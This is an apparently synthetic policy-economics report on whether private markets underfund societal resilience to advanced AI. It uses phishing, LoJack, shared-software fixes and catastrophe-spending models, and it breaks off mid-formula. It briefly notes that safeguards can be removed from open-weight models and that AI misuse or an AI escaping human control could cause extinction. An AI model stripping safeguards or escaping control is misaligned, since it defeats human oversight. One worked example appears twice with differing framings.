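# Do markets adequately fund societal resilience to advanced AI?

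## What societal resilience to advanced AI is and when it is adequately funded

Societal resilience to advanced AI is a society's capacity to limit the harm AI capabilities cause once people have access to them. "Advanced AI" here means systems at least as capable as the strongest current models, whoever runs them. Software companies add to resilience when they patch flaws quickly, health agencies when they detect a new pathogen early, and hospitals when they keep working through an outage. Private firms have reasons to pay for some of this work. The question is whether those reasons lead them to spend enough, and answering it requires a standard for "enough".

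### Adaptation and the capacity for it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five stages. A developer creates a capability, and the capability diffuses, or becomes available to various users. Someone then uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact.

Their running example is spear phishing, which is sending someone a fraudulent message, written for them in particular, to trick them into giving up a password, money or access to a computer system. The use is a criminal having a general-purpose AI model write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when one employee believes the message and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its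 weak points.

Society can step in at any stage. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two stages capability-modifying: a developer trains the model to refuse suspicious requests, filters what goes in and out, or releases it to a few customers first. Measures at the later stages they call adaptation, which reduces the expected harm while taking as given which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread. (Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and building flood defences.) Adaptation comes in three forms:

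- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer keeps its employees' names and contact details off the public web, and the police make punishment more likely.
- Defence lets the attempt happen but makes it fail. The company trains its staff, installs tools that flag suspect emails, and requires a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones. For ordinary financial fraud, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay by one of the same researchers, suggests insurance or compensation for victims.

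Bernardi and colleagues argue against relying on models' own safeguards, partly because models become cheaper to develop. Training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can build a given capability, and some of them will leave the safeguards off. People with access to a model's internal parameters can also remove safeguards cheaply. Finally, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a phishing email asking an accounts clerk to look at an invoice reads much like a real supplier's email.

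In this framework, resilience is the capacity to adapt, which happens in a cycle of three steps. People identify and assess the risks, then find and compare possible responses, then carry out the chosen ones and measure how well they work. With phishing, somebody has to notice that the fraudulent emails have improved, somebody has to test whether staff training still helps, and thousands of organisations have to act on the answer. The last step can fail even when the first two succeed. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of smoking, whose danger was widely understood decades before measures were taken against it.

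Other definitions differ slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), a review guided by over 100 experts, counts four things as resilience: making an AI-related shock less likely or less severe, keeping vital functions going during it, restoring normal service afterwards, and changing society so that the next shock does less damage. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) notes a tension in the term, because coping with a shock can mean restoring old arrangements, while adapting to it can mean replacing them. These differences matter little for judging funding, because every definition covers the same filters, sensors and backups.

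A more important objection to the whole idea is that talk of resilience treats the technology as inevitable and passes responsibility to the people downstream of it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports this complaint and warns that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. The complaint has some merit. If a developer could prevent a given harm for less than it costs everyone else to adapt, money spent on adaptation is partly a cost the developer has imposed on others. How much resilience a society needs therefore depends on how much restraint developers show, and Bernardi and colleagues intend adaptation to complement that restraint.

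### What AI can do in 2026

Restraint by the leading AI companies now gives society limited time to prepare. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, in the summer of 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, with its cyber capabilities doubling roughly every five months. Chinese models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the leaders by about eight months. On that basis, Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have wide access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos, from the American developer Anthropic, by the end of 2026. That left the United States about four months to prepare.

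Phishing crossed its own threshold earlier. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which Heiding and colleagues automated both the research on each target and the writing of the email. Some 54% of recipients clicked, as many as clicked on messages by human experts, against 12% for conventional phishing. The models of 2024 are long out of date, so the figure is better read as a floor. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers had one group of people rate AI-written messages and another rate phishing emails from an industry archive. Both groups knew a moderate amount about phishing, and the AI-written messages aroused less suspicion, especially the more personal ones. (Ratings in a study are some distance from money lost, of course.)

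Criminals no longer need much skill to exploit this. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) describes subscription kits for an attack in which the victim goes to a genuine Microsoft login page and enters a code the attacker has generated. The victim completes every security check, and the attacker gets the resulting access. One such service generated tens of millions of phishing emails, according to Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026). These attacks lack the bad spelling and odd web addresses that staff have learned to look for.

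### The rule for adequate funding

Three terms from economics describe what can go wrong with the funding of defences. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in making it. When a phisher steals a shop's customer records, the shop pays for the clean-up and loses some business, but its customers, who had no say in its security budget, suffer the identity theft. A firm that secures its email creates a positive externality, because it also protects the suppliers who trust messages from its address.

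A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and that non-payers cannot be prevented from using. An openly published list of phishing websites is close to a pure public good, because a thousand firms can use it to block those sites without making it less available to others, and nobody can stop a firm that paid nothing from using it. Much of the first two steps of the adaptation cycle is similar, because knowledge of a threat is available to everyone once it is published. That invites free riding, which means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it.

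How much of a public good should a society buy? Let G be the amount of protection, Bᵢ(G) the harm in dollars that it spares person or firm i, and C(G) its cost. Society gains most where the sum of all the benefits, less the cost, is greatest. At that point

B₁′(G) + B₂′(G) + … + Bₙ′(G) = C′(G),

where the prime stands for the change brought by one more unit. In words, spending should continue until everyone's marginal benefits, added together, have fallen to the marginal cost. Economists call this the Samuelson condition, after Paul Samuelson, who set it out in 1954. Put in terms of money, funding is adequate when the last dollar prevents one dollar of harm, counting harm to everyone. A private buyer, say firm 1, compares only its own B₁′ with the cost. Each further unit of protection usually does less good than the one before, so the firm's own benefit falls to the level of the cost sooner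 than the sum does, and the firm stops there.

Suppose an analyst who maintains the list of phishing sites costs $100,000 a year. The first analyst saves a large bank $300,000 a year and each of 100 smaller firms $20,000, and every further analyst saves half as much as the one before. The bank will hire two, since the second saves it $150,000 but a third would save it only $75,000. No smaller firm will hire the third, who would save each of them only $5,000. But the third would save all 101 firms a combined $575,000, and each additional analyst up to the fifth would save them more than the salary. Adequate funding would therefore pay for five analysts, three more than the bank will hire. Those three would cost $300,000 a year and prevent about $1 million of harm.

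A security vendor can get around this by putting the list behind a subscription and charging all 101 firms. The list is then no longer a public good in the strict sense. But the vendor shuts out anyone who cannot pay, even though serving one more firm would cost it almost nothing.

Adequate funding in this sense still leaves some victims, because a sixth analyst would prevent some losses, but less than the analyst's salary. Harm is weighted by its probability, so a defence against a rare catastrophe can be worth its cost even in years when nothing happens. A shortfall does not by itself show that a government would do better. A market failure is a case in which voluntary trade yields less total benefit than some feasible alternative, and a badly run public programme may not yield more than the market does.

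In practice, the benefits are the hardest part of the rule to estimate. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI-related harm, so anyone who applies the rule must accept wide margins of error.

### Will private buyers get there?

On the optimistic view, firms, insurers and security vendors will pay for resilience because they bear the losses. Jackson (2026) gives much of the reasoning in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organisation RAND. A company's gain from AI is the benefit less the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption, so a company that handles these better should outperform its rivals over time. In Jackson's illustration, a company that adopts advanced AI later than the leader, but has incident costs 5% lower, eventually overtakes it. Firms made their supply chains more resilient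 once it was clear that keeping minimal stock could hurt profits, and Jackson expects similar prudence about AI to be profitable, perhaps with a push from business insurers. Protected firms would also help stop harm from spreading to others.

On this view, nobody has to forecast how AI will develop. A bank that keeps losing money to phishing will buy a better filter, vendors will compete to sell it one, and the same AI that writes phishing emails can help catch them. Simons and colleagues cite a related argument from complexity theory, that decentralised actors adapt faster because they have better information about local failures.

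Jackson's case shows that firms have something to gain from resilience, but not that they act on it. The 5% is an assumption, and Jackson calls the neglect of resilience as a source of advantage "a missed opportunity". In a Deloitte survey that Jackson quotes, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. That may be no more than the usual lag with a new technology.

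The pessimistic answer is that private buyers bear too little of the loss, or foresee it too late. Bengio and colleagues hold that the benefits of resilience are diffuse, which leads individual organisations to underinvest, and that AI developers bear only some of the potential costs of their systems. When an AI-written email empties a pensioner's savings account, the model's developer ordinarily loses nothing. Those who do bear losses may lack the means to prevent them. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, accepts that many large companies can spend heavily on their own cyber defence but expects organisations with fewer resources to struggle. (The foundation makes grants in this field and has ties to a leading developer, so it is hardly a neutral witness.)

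Jackson also gives an argument for this side. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers worried that businesses would hold back on protection because a less careful partner could pass damage on to them anyway. For example, a company that has trained its own staff can still receive a phishing email from a supplier's hijacked account. The less other firms spend on protection, the less a firm gains from its own spending, so all of them may end up spending little.

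Timing is a separate concern. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish reactive from proactive adaptation. Reactive adaptation works tolerably well against phishing, because the losses are many and mostly survivable, and people can learn from each one. It works badly where the first loss is enormous. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has little reason of its own to protect the public from a disaster whose damage would far exceed its assets. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* raises the same concern about AI developers, since in the worst case the risk to the public could far outweigh their private incentive to prevent misuse. Defence also may not keep pace with attack without help. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* gives an optimistic view of what AI could do for defenders, but makes it conditional on coordination and action.

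If both complaints are right, their effects multiply. A firm that bears half the losses from a breach, and expects half as many breaches as will occur, counts only a quarter of the benefit of preventing them when it sets its budget. Deciding between the optimists and the pessimists therefore requires knowing both how much of the loss private buyers bear and how well they foresee it.

This report first sorts defences by who gains from each, since a company's spam filter and a public list of phishing sites need different buyers. It then estimates how much spending would be enough. Next, it examines whether financial markets anticipate general AI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. If investors expect it, interest rates and asset prices should reflect that. The report then covers what companies, governments and donors spend now, and tests the answer against four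 cases: the cybersecurity industry, shared software and encryption, the laws and insurance that might make firms pay for harm to others, and biological defence.

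## Which defences private buyers have a reason to pay for

Defences against AI-enabled harm differ in how much of their benefit goes to the buyer. A hospital's backup generator keeps its own wards running, while a laboratory that detects a new virus early protects millions of people who will never pay it. Most defences fall somewhere between these two, and five questions help to place them.

1. Who gains, and can they pay? A firm readily protects its own files, and less readily its customers'. Need alone does not create a buyer, either. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, a drug company that spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine and then essentially shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine based on the same technology.
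2. Can the seller exclude people who do not pay? A vendor can switch off an unpaid subscription. Nobody can withhold the benefit of an epidemic that ended early.
3. Does one buyer's protection help other people or harm them? A firm that clears malicious software from its network stops infecting its suppliers, but a firm that looks hard to rob may send the robbers next door.
4. When does the gain arrive? A spam filter saves money within weeks. A stockpile of masks may sit unused for 20 years, by which time the manager who bought it has retired.
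5. Would the payer survive the loss? Take a firm with $10 million in assets and a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss, capped by its assets, is only $100,000.

### When protection spills over

Whether a defence helps or harms the neighbours can depend on whether attackers can see it. The best evidence comes from LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets the police trace the car after a theft. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one, so thieves had to fear it in every car, and thefts fell for everybody. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1997) estimated that buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more LoJack was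 as much as 15 times its cost, yet few drivers had a reason to buy one.

In Mexico the same device had the opposite effect on other drivers. Ford fitted it to certain models in certain states and advertised the fact. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) found that thefts of those cars fell by about 55%, but that most of the prevented thefts were replaced by thefts of unprotected cars in neighbouring states.

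Cyber defence probably has both effects. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a firm with N "attack surfaces", such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, facing an attacker who uses AI. Let R be the effect of one more unit of the attacker's AI on the chance of a break-in, divided by the effect of one more unit of the defender's. If the firm's analysts must split their attention evenly across the surfaces, then at the start of the arms race

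R = αN / (δs[1 + γ(N − 1)]).

Here α is the power of the attacker's AI, δ is the effectiveness of the defender's, and s is the firm's capacity to process warning signs. The term γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a warning on one surface helps detection on the others. The attacker's advantage grows in proportion to N when γ is 0, but N cancels out when γ is 1, so a firm with many surfaces is then no worse off than one with few.

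A firm can raise γ within its own network, but some campaigns can be spotted only by combining data from many firms. Each firm that contributes data gets only its own share of the benefit. Bono therefore expects firms to spend too much on pushing attackers towards one another and too little on pooling their warnings. Bono adds this last part to the model as an economic argument and does not derive it formally. If it is right, a rise in security budgets is weak evidence that society is safer, because some of the money only changes who the victims are.

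### Eight defences compared

The table applies the five questions to eight defences. The entries are rough judgements about the typical case.

| Defence | Who gains | Can non-payers be excluded? | Effect on others | When the gain arrives | Would the payer survive the loss? | Private demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint protection (software guarding each laptop and server) | Mostly the buyer | Yes | Mixed: less infection, some diversion | Within months | Usually | Strong |
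| Backup power | The buyer and those it serves | Yes | Helps | At the next outage | Usually | Strong for short outages, weak for long ones |
| Threat sharing | All targets of the same attackers | Yes, in a members' club | Helps members, may divert attacks to others | Within days | Usually | Moderate |
| Open-source patches (fixes to software that anyone may use free) | Every user of the code | No | Helps | Once users install them | Usually | Weak, unless a large user pays |
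| Media authentication (data showing where an image came from) | Publishers and audiences | For signing, but not for checking | Helps | After wide adoption | Usually | Weak at first |
| Pathogen surveillance | Everyone | No | Helps | In a rare outbreak | Often not | Very weak |
| Vaccine for a pathogen that has not yet appeared | Everyone at risk | Yes, from the doses | Helps | Perhaps never | Often not | Very weak without a government order |
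| Forensic tools that trace an attack to its source | All potential victims | No | Helps, by deterring attackers | Before an attack, if attackers know of the tools | Often not | Very weak outside government |

Threat information already exists and can be copied for almost nothing, but sharing it means admitting to an incident. Takshashila's *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, argues that a company that discloses misuse of its product risks a lower share price, attention from regulators and a damaged reputation, while competitors that keep quiet avoid these penalties. Confidential sharing among members of a group reduces these risks but does little for small firms outside it.

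### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

How badly a group underfunds a shared defence depends on how its members' efforts combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) compared the usual case, in which contributions add up, with cases in which the group's protection depends only on the smallest contribution or only on the largest. Varian applied the three cases to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* and illustrated them with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total work put into one wall, on the height of that wall's lowest point, or on the height of the highest of several walls.

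In Varian's model, person i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and gains vᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the combined effort and each addition to F raises that probability by less than the one before. Each person chooses the effort that maximises vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ.

Under total effort, F is the sum of everyone's contributions, as when programmers hunt for flaws in shared code. In this model, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. Suppose there are n identical people, each with benefit v = 1 and cost c = 1. Private effort stops where P′ = 1, but the group would gain from more effort until nP′ = 1. The right amount of effort therefore grows with the group while the actual amount stays the same, so a flaw that threatens ten thousand firms gets no more attention than one that threatens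 ten.

In the weakest-link case, F is the smallest contribution. A supply chain works like this if criminals can enter through its least careful member and then reach all the rest. Free riding is less tempting because a member who slackens lowers everyone's protection, including their own. If the members are identical, they can settle on the effort that is best for the group, however large the group is. Hirshleifer likewise found the shortfall much milder in this case, and used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their part.

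In practice, however, members differ, and the one with the least to gain per dollar spent sets the level of reliability for the whole group. A larger group is more likely to include a member with very little to gain per dollar, so in Varian's model reliability falls as the group grows. Members with more to gain can then benefit from subsidising the one with the least.

Even when a group's members are identical, they can all end up neglecting protection, a problem that worried researchers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, found that when firms' risks depend on one another's precautions, there are two stable outcomes for a wide range of costs and risks, one in which everyone invests in protection and one in which nobody does. In laboratory games of this kind, groups that start out large never coordinate efficiently, according to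 *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, but experimenters can build a large, well-coordinated group by starting small and adding people who know its history. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, work out the smallest coalition of firms whose investment would lead all the others to invest, and show that it is also the cheapest.

Under best shot, F is the largest single contribution, so once one team has found a fix or a vaccine, a second team's lesser effort adds nothing. Everyone would prefer that someone else do the work, and Hirshleifer found that total provision falls further short than when F is the sum of everyone's efforts. In Varian's model the two cases are equally bad, because one person does all the work in both. In either model, a best-shot defence needs one well-funded effort, and spreading the money thinly over many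 participants would waste it.

*Identifying Tipping Points in a Decision-Theoretic Model of Network Security* (2012) describes later work that adds a fourth game, "weakest target", in which the attacker can choose among victims. As in the Mexican car thefts, each defender has a reason to stay slightly better protected than the neighbours.

Varian also considers how hard an attacker will try. Suppose each unit of effort costs the defender c and the attacker d, a working system is worth v to the defender, and a failure is worth w to the attacker. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If it is larger, the defender has to make as much effort as possible. AI that makes attacks cheaper lowers d, so it can push a firm from spending little on defence to spending as much as it can. This supports the optimists up to a point,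 since such a firm will spend more without being told to by government, but the extra spending goes on its own protection.

### One flaw and a thousand firms

Suppose 1,000 firms run the same software, and each expects to lose $50,000 a year from a flaw in it. A one-time fix costs $2 million and protects every user. It would save the firms an expected $50 million a year in total, so it would pay for itself in about two weeks.

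Suppose 1,000 firms use the same software, and a $2 million fix would save each of them $50,000 a year. A firm that paid for the fix alone would need 40 years to recover the money, and software rarely lasts that long. Even if the savings continued forever, they would be worth only $1 million today at a 5% interest rate, which is half the cost. If the firms split the bill equally, each would pay $2,000 to save $50,000 a year. But a firm that refuses while the others pay gets the same fix for free. If every firm reasons this way, together they keep losing $50 million a year.

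The easiest solution is for one dominant user to pay. If one of the firms is a bank that loses $3 million a year from the flaw, the bank will pay for the fix and the other 999 will benefit. This works well for a single fix, which is either done or not done. It works less well for a defence that comes in larger or smaller amounts, because the bank will stop paying when its own needs are met, as it did with the list of phishing sites. Two banks may also wait for each other to pay. In Varian's model, when people contribute in turn, the first to move can sometimes leave the whole bill to the next person, and the system ends up no more reliable than if both had chosen at the same time, and possibly less.

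Bundling solves the problem if all the firms already buy from one seller. A cloud company can repair the flaw for every customer and recover the $2 million through its prices. This works only if the seller has something to charge for, which free software projects usually don't, and if customers will pay for security they can seldom inspect. By Bono's argument, large platforms may also have an advantage because they see warnings from many customers and can connect them.

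A club charges dues and restricts the benefit to members. This suits information that quickly loses its value, such as the addresses criminals are currently using, but not a published fix, which anyone can copy.

Under an assurance contract, each firm pledges $2,000 on condition that all 1,000 sign, and otherwise pays nothing. A firm can no longer benefit without paying, because its refusal cancels the fix. But a single stubborn or inattentive firm can now block the deal. The organiser could ask for $2,500 each and go ahead with 800 signatures, but then every firm may hope to be among the 200 that do not pay. Promising signers a small bonus if the deal fails makes signing more attractive, though somebody has to fund the bonus. Such contracts are most likely to work when the beneficiaries are few, easy to identify and sure of what they would gain, and the potential victims of a future pandemic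 meet none of these conditions.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has looked for methods that do not need a list of beneficiaries. His *d/acc* (2025) argues for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. He wants to do this without giving more power to central authorities, so he favours open designs that anyone may use. These designs are hard to sell, as he acknowledges, and need another source of money.

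One such source is quadratic funding, which Buterin helped to develop. Donors make gifts c₁, c₂, … to a project, and a matching fund tops them up until the project has

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

If each of the 1,000 firms gives $2, the project receives the full $2 million. If one firm gives $2,000 and the rest give nothing, it receives only $2,000. The formula rewards projects that help many people a little. In the first case, though, the firms supply only $2,000 and the matching fund supplies the other $1,998,000. The method is a way to allocate money, but a philanthropist or a government still has to provide nearly all of it.

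Buterin also acknowledges that quadratic funding can become a popularity contest that overlooks obscure but essential software. He says retroactive funding, which rewards work that has already proved useful, can rely on a small panel of experts, whose friends then have an advantage. In deep funding, Buterin's newer scheme, jurors answer only narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people answer broad ones badly. In one study, people would pay about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Competing AI models fill in the remaining comparisons, and the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers gets the most weight.

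### Comparing markets with real governments

Some shortfalls will remain under all of these arrangements, and a government may or may not do better. The economist Harold Demsetz made this point in 1969 against Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets invest too little in invention and that government, or another body outside the profit system, should therefore finance it. Demsetz called Arrow's reasoning the "nirvana approach" because it compares a real market with an ideal. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank in Canada, likens it to watching only the first of two skaters in a contest and then awarding the prize to the second.

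Demsetz also warned against treating every missing market as a failure. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost too much, and that is not inefficient. Similarly, firms may not organise a joint defence because organising is expensive. Suppose finding, persuading and billing each of the 1,000 firms costs $1,500. The fix then costs $3.5 million in total, which is still far less than losses of $50 million a year. But if the flaw would cost each firm only $3,000 before the software is retired, the total benefit is $3 million and the firms are right not to fund the fix.

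Governments have an advantage because they can tax people who would otherwise ride free. The advantage is smaller when the gain is distant. A minister who pays for pathogen detection has to find the money in this year's budget, but the outbreak it prevents would probably have happened under a successor. Demsetz observed that officials can be averse to risk too, especially the risk of losing votes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that AI safety needs commitment over years or decades, while elections often bring in leaders who put competitiveness first. Governments can also add to the danger. Buterin points out that research they funded may have started the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

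Public money can also pay for things nobody uses. Moulange argues that this happens in defensive acceleration in biology, where researchers often release AI tools meant to speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers want them. Companies are less prone to this mistake because customers pay only for what helps them. Where no customer exists, Moulange recommends that funders ask the intended users first, give them early versions and measure the improvement in randomised trials. Funders also need to choose technologies that favour the defender. AI that designs proteins can improve a vaccine or a pathogen about equally well, whereas tools for tracing an engineered pathogen to its laboratory don't help attackers.

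Demsetz's objection is strongest when the expected gain is modest or the people running the public programme cannot tell whether it is working, and weak when the gain is many times the cost. If a government paid $20 million for the original fix, ten times the proper price, the firms' savings would cover it within five months, although the taxes would do some economic harm. At that price, fixing the smaller flaw would cost far more than it was worth.

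### States as free riders

No world government can tax countries, so the same problem arises between them. A patch, a warning about a new pathogen or a method for testing dangerous models can help every country, whoever pays. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) argues that states may underinvest in AI safety because they can benefit from what others spend. (The paper covers more than resilience, including how to make AI systems themselves safe.) It applies the same three cases: common standards need many countries to contribute, monitoring is only as good as it is in the least watchful country, and a technical breakthrough needs resources concentrated in one place and then a way to share the result.

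Like the bank, a large state may pay regardless if its own gain exceeds the whole cost. Blomquist and colleagues call such states a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term, but warn that powers acting separately may drive each other into a race. They also caution that treating safety as a global public good, and so as everybody's job, can weaken the pressure on the few companies and states that create most of the risk, and that companies may cut their own safety research if others expect them to give the results away.

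Whether rivals can cooperate depends partly on what each would do if it trusted the others. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by neglecting safety whatever the others choose. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that AI governance may instead be an assurance problem, in which each state would choose safety if it were confident that the others would. Reliable verification might be enough to solve an assurance problem, although software is hard to verify. If states face a prisoner's dilemma, they also need rewards or penalties, and no global authority exists to impose them.

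Rivals are more likely to cooperate on defences that give each other little advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by scientists from several regions, compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. It names risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification methods as areas where AI developers and states could do the same. Sharing tools that find software flaws is riskier, because a state that shares one to help others patch their systems also helps them break into its own.

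## How to estimate how much spending would be enough

To apply the rule that the last dollar spent should prevent one dollar of harm, an analyst has to estimate how large the harm would be and how much of it each extra dollar would prevent. Economists have made such estimates for protecting a single company's data and for protecting humanity from extinction. Their estimates of how much to spend range from nothing to most of total consumption, and much of the difference comes from assumptions about how effectively spending reduces harm.

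### One firm's security budget

The usual starting point is a model from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm wants to protect some data, such as its customer list. An attack currently has a chance v of succeeding. Let L be the cost of a successful attack to the firm, multiplied by the probability that anyone tries one. The firm therefore expects to lose vL. If it spends a further z dollars on security, the chance of success falls to S(z), and its net gain is

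[v − S(z)]L − z.

Each extra dollar lowers the chance by less than the dollar before. The gain is therefore greatest at the amount z* where one more dollar saves exactly one dollar:

−S′(z*)L = 1.

Gordon and Loeb calculate the best amount to spend for two families of breach function, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where a larger α or β makes spending more effective. In both families, the best amount is always below vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss.

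Suppose z* is the total amount worth spending, and the last dollar of it cuts the remaining chance of a breach by a fraction h. That dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so the remaining expected loss is 1/h. Every earlier dollar cut the chance by at least the same fraction, so the expected loss before any spending was at least e^(hz*)/h. The ratio of spending to that original loss is therefore at most hz* × e^(−hz*), which is never more than 1/e.

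A firm that faces a 50% chance of a breach costing $10 million has an expected loss of $5 million, so it should spend at most $1.84 million. The best amount is often much lower. If β is 1, for example, it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss, or $1.25 million here. The firm would spend that much if doing so would halve the chance of a breach.

Greater danger does not always justify greater spending. If the chance of a breach is S = v^(αz + 1), where v is the chance without extra security, z is the extra spending and α is how effective that spending is, then very vulnerable data cost so much to protect that a firm may do best to spend nothing extra on protecting them. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, where a breach would lose the firm L = $400,000, extra security is worth buying only if v is between about 10% and 70%.

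### Counting harm to everyone

Gordon and Loeb left harm to others for later research. The simplest way to include it is to count everyone's losses instead of only the firm's. If the same breach would do $40 million of harm in total, including $10 million to the firm, the expected harm is $20 million and the most society should spend to prevent it is $7.36 million.

The shortfall can differ from the $5.52 million gap between the two ceilings. If $1.25 million halves the chance of a breach and β is 1, the best amount for society is $3.75 million. The firm would spend only $1.25 million, so the shortfall is $2.5 million. Spending that extra money would lower the chance of a breach from 25% to 12.5%, preventing $5 million of expected harm. In this example, harm four times as large justifies only three times the spending, because each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the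 last.

Counting everyone's harm also changes which systems are worth protecting. In the $400,000 example, if the harm to everyone were $1.6 million, extra security would be worth buying whenever the chance of a breach was between about 1.5% and 94%. A clinic with very outdated software may be right to spend nothing if it counts only its own losses, even though its patients and suppliers would gain more than the protection would cost.

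Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extend the model to spending that reduces the size of a loss as well as its probability. This brings the model closer to resilience, since a backup doesn't keep intruders out but reduces the loss if they get in. They also allow for attackers who move on to another victim, and they use legal cases to estimate the share of harm to others that firms already have to pay for.

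### When the 37% rule fails

People trust the rule more than its proof justifies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) tells organisations to spend no more than a third of the expected harm on controlling their AI agents, and says a programme that spends more is "over-insuring". Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for their two families and left open whether it held more widely. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an article on using the model, acknowledges exceptions but also credits two mathematicians, Lelarge and Baryshnikov, with generalising the result. The proof above works whenever each additional dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it.

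That condition can fail if enough money removes a threat completely. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* uses the function S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of complete safety. As spending approaches b, each dollar removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk. With a function of this kind, the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions, and 100% if one smoothness condition is relaxed.

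Large fixed costs have a similar effect, and Gordon and Loeb assumed there were none. If a firm can remove an expected loss of $5 million only by replacing an old system for $4 million, it should replace the system, even though the price is 80% of the expected loss.

Attackers also react to defences, but Gordon and Loeb's model holds attackers' behaviour fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. A defender may then do best to spend as much as the potential loss, and a small change in vulnerability can switch the best policy from going all in to spending nothing. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender may do best to spend nothing extra, to spend just enough to deter the attacker, or to spend extra while attacks continue. Bono finds that a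 defender's investment in AI can make the attacker's own AI more profitable, because there is more defence to wear down. In all the models where attackers react, a firm that estimates S from last year's attacks may misjudge what its next dollar will achieve.

The right amount of spending also depends on timing. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) finds that a budget that responds to each attack does better than a fixed one, because attacks tend to come in bursts and defences go out of date. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* finds that the efficient level of protection rises when the model treats defences as assets that last for years. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021), by contrast, finds that the prospect of a technological shift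 can lower the efficient level. This could apply to many firms now, if they expect AI to replace the systems they would be paying to protect.

### Jones's estimate for a catastrophe

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers the most extreme loss, human extinction, caused either by people misusing AI or by an AI system escaping human control. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

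Jones first gives a rough formula. If s is the share of GDP that society should spend each year,

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses values meant to be cautious (0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V) and gets 1.8%.

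The full model specifies how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ks).

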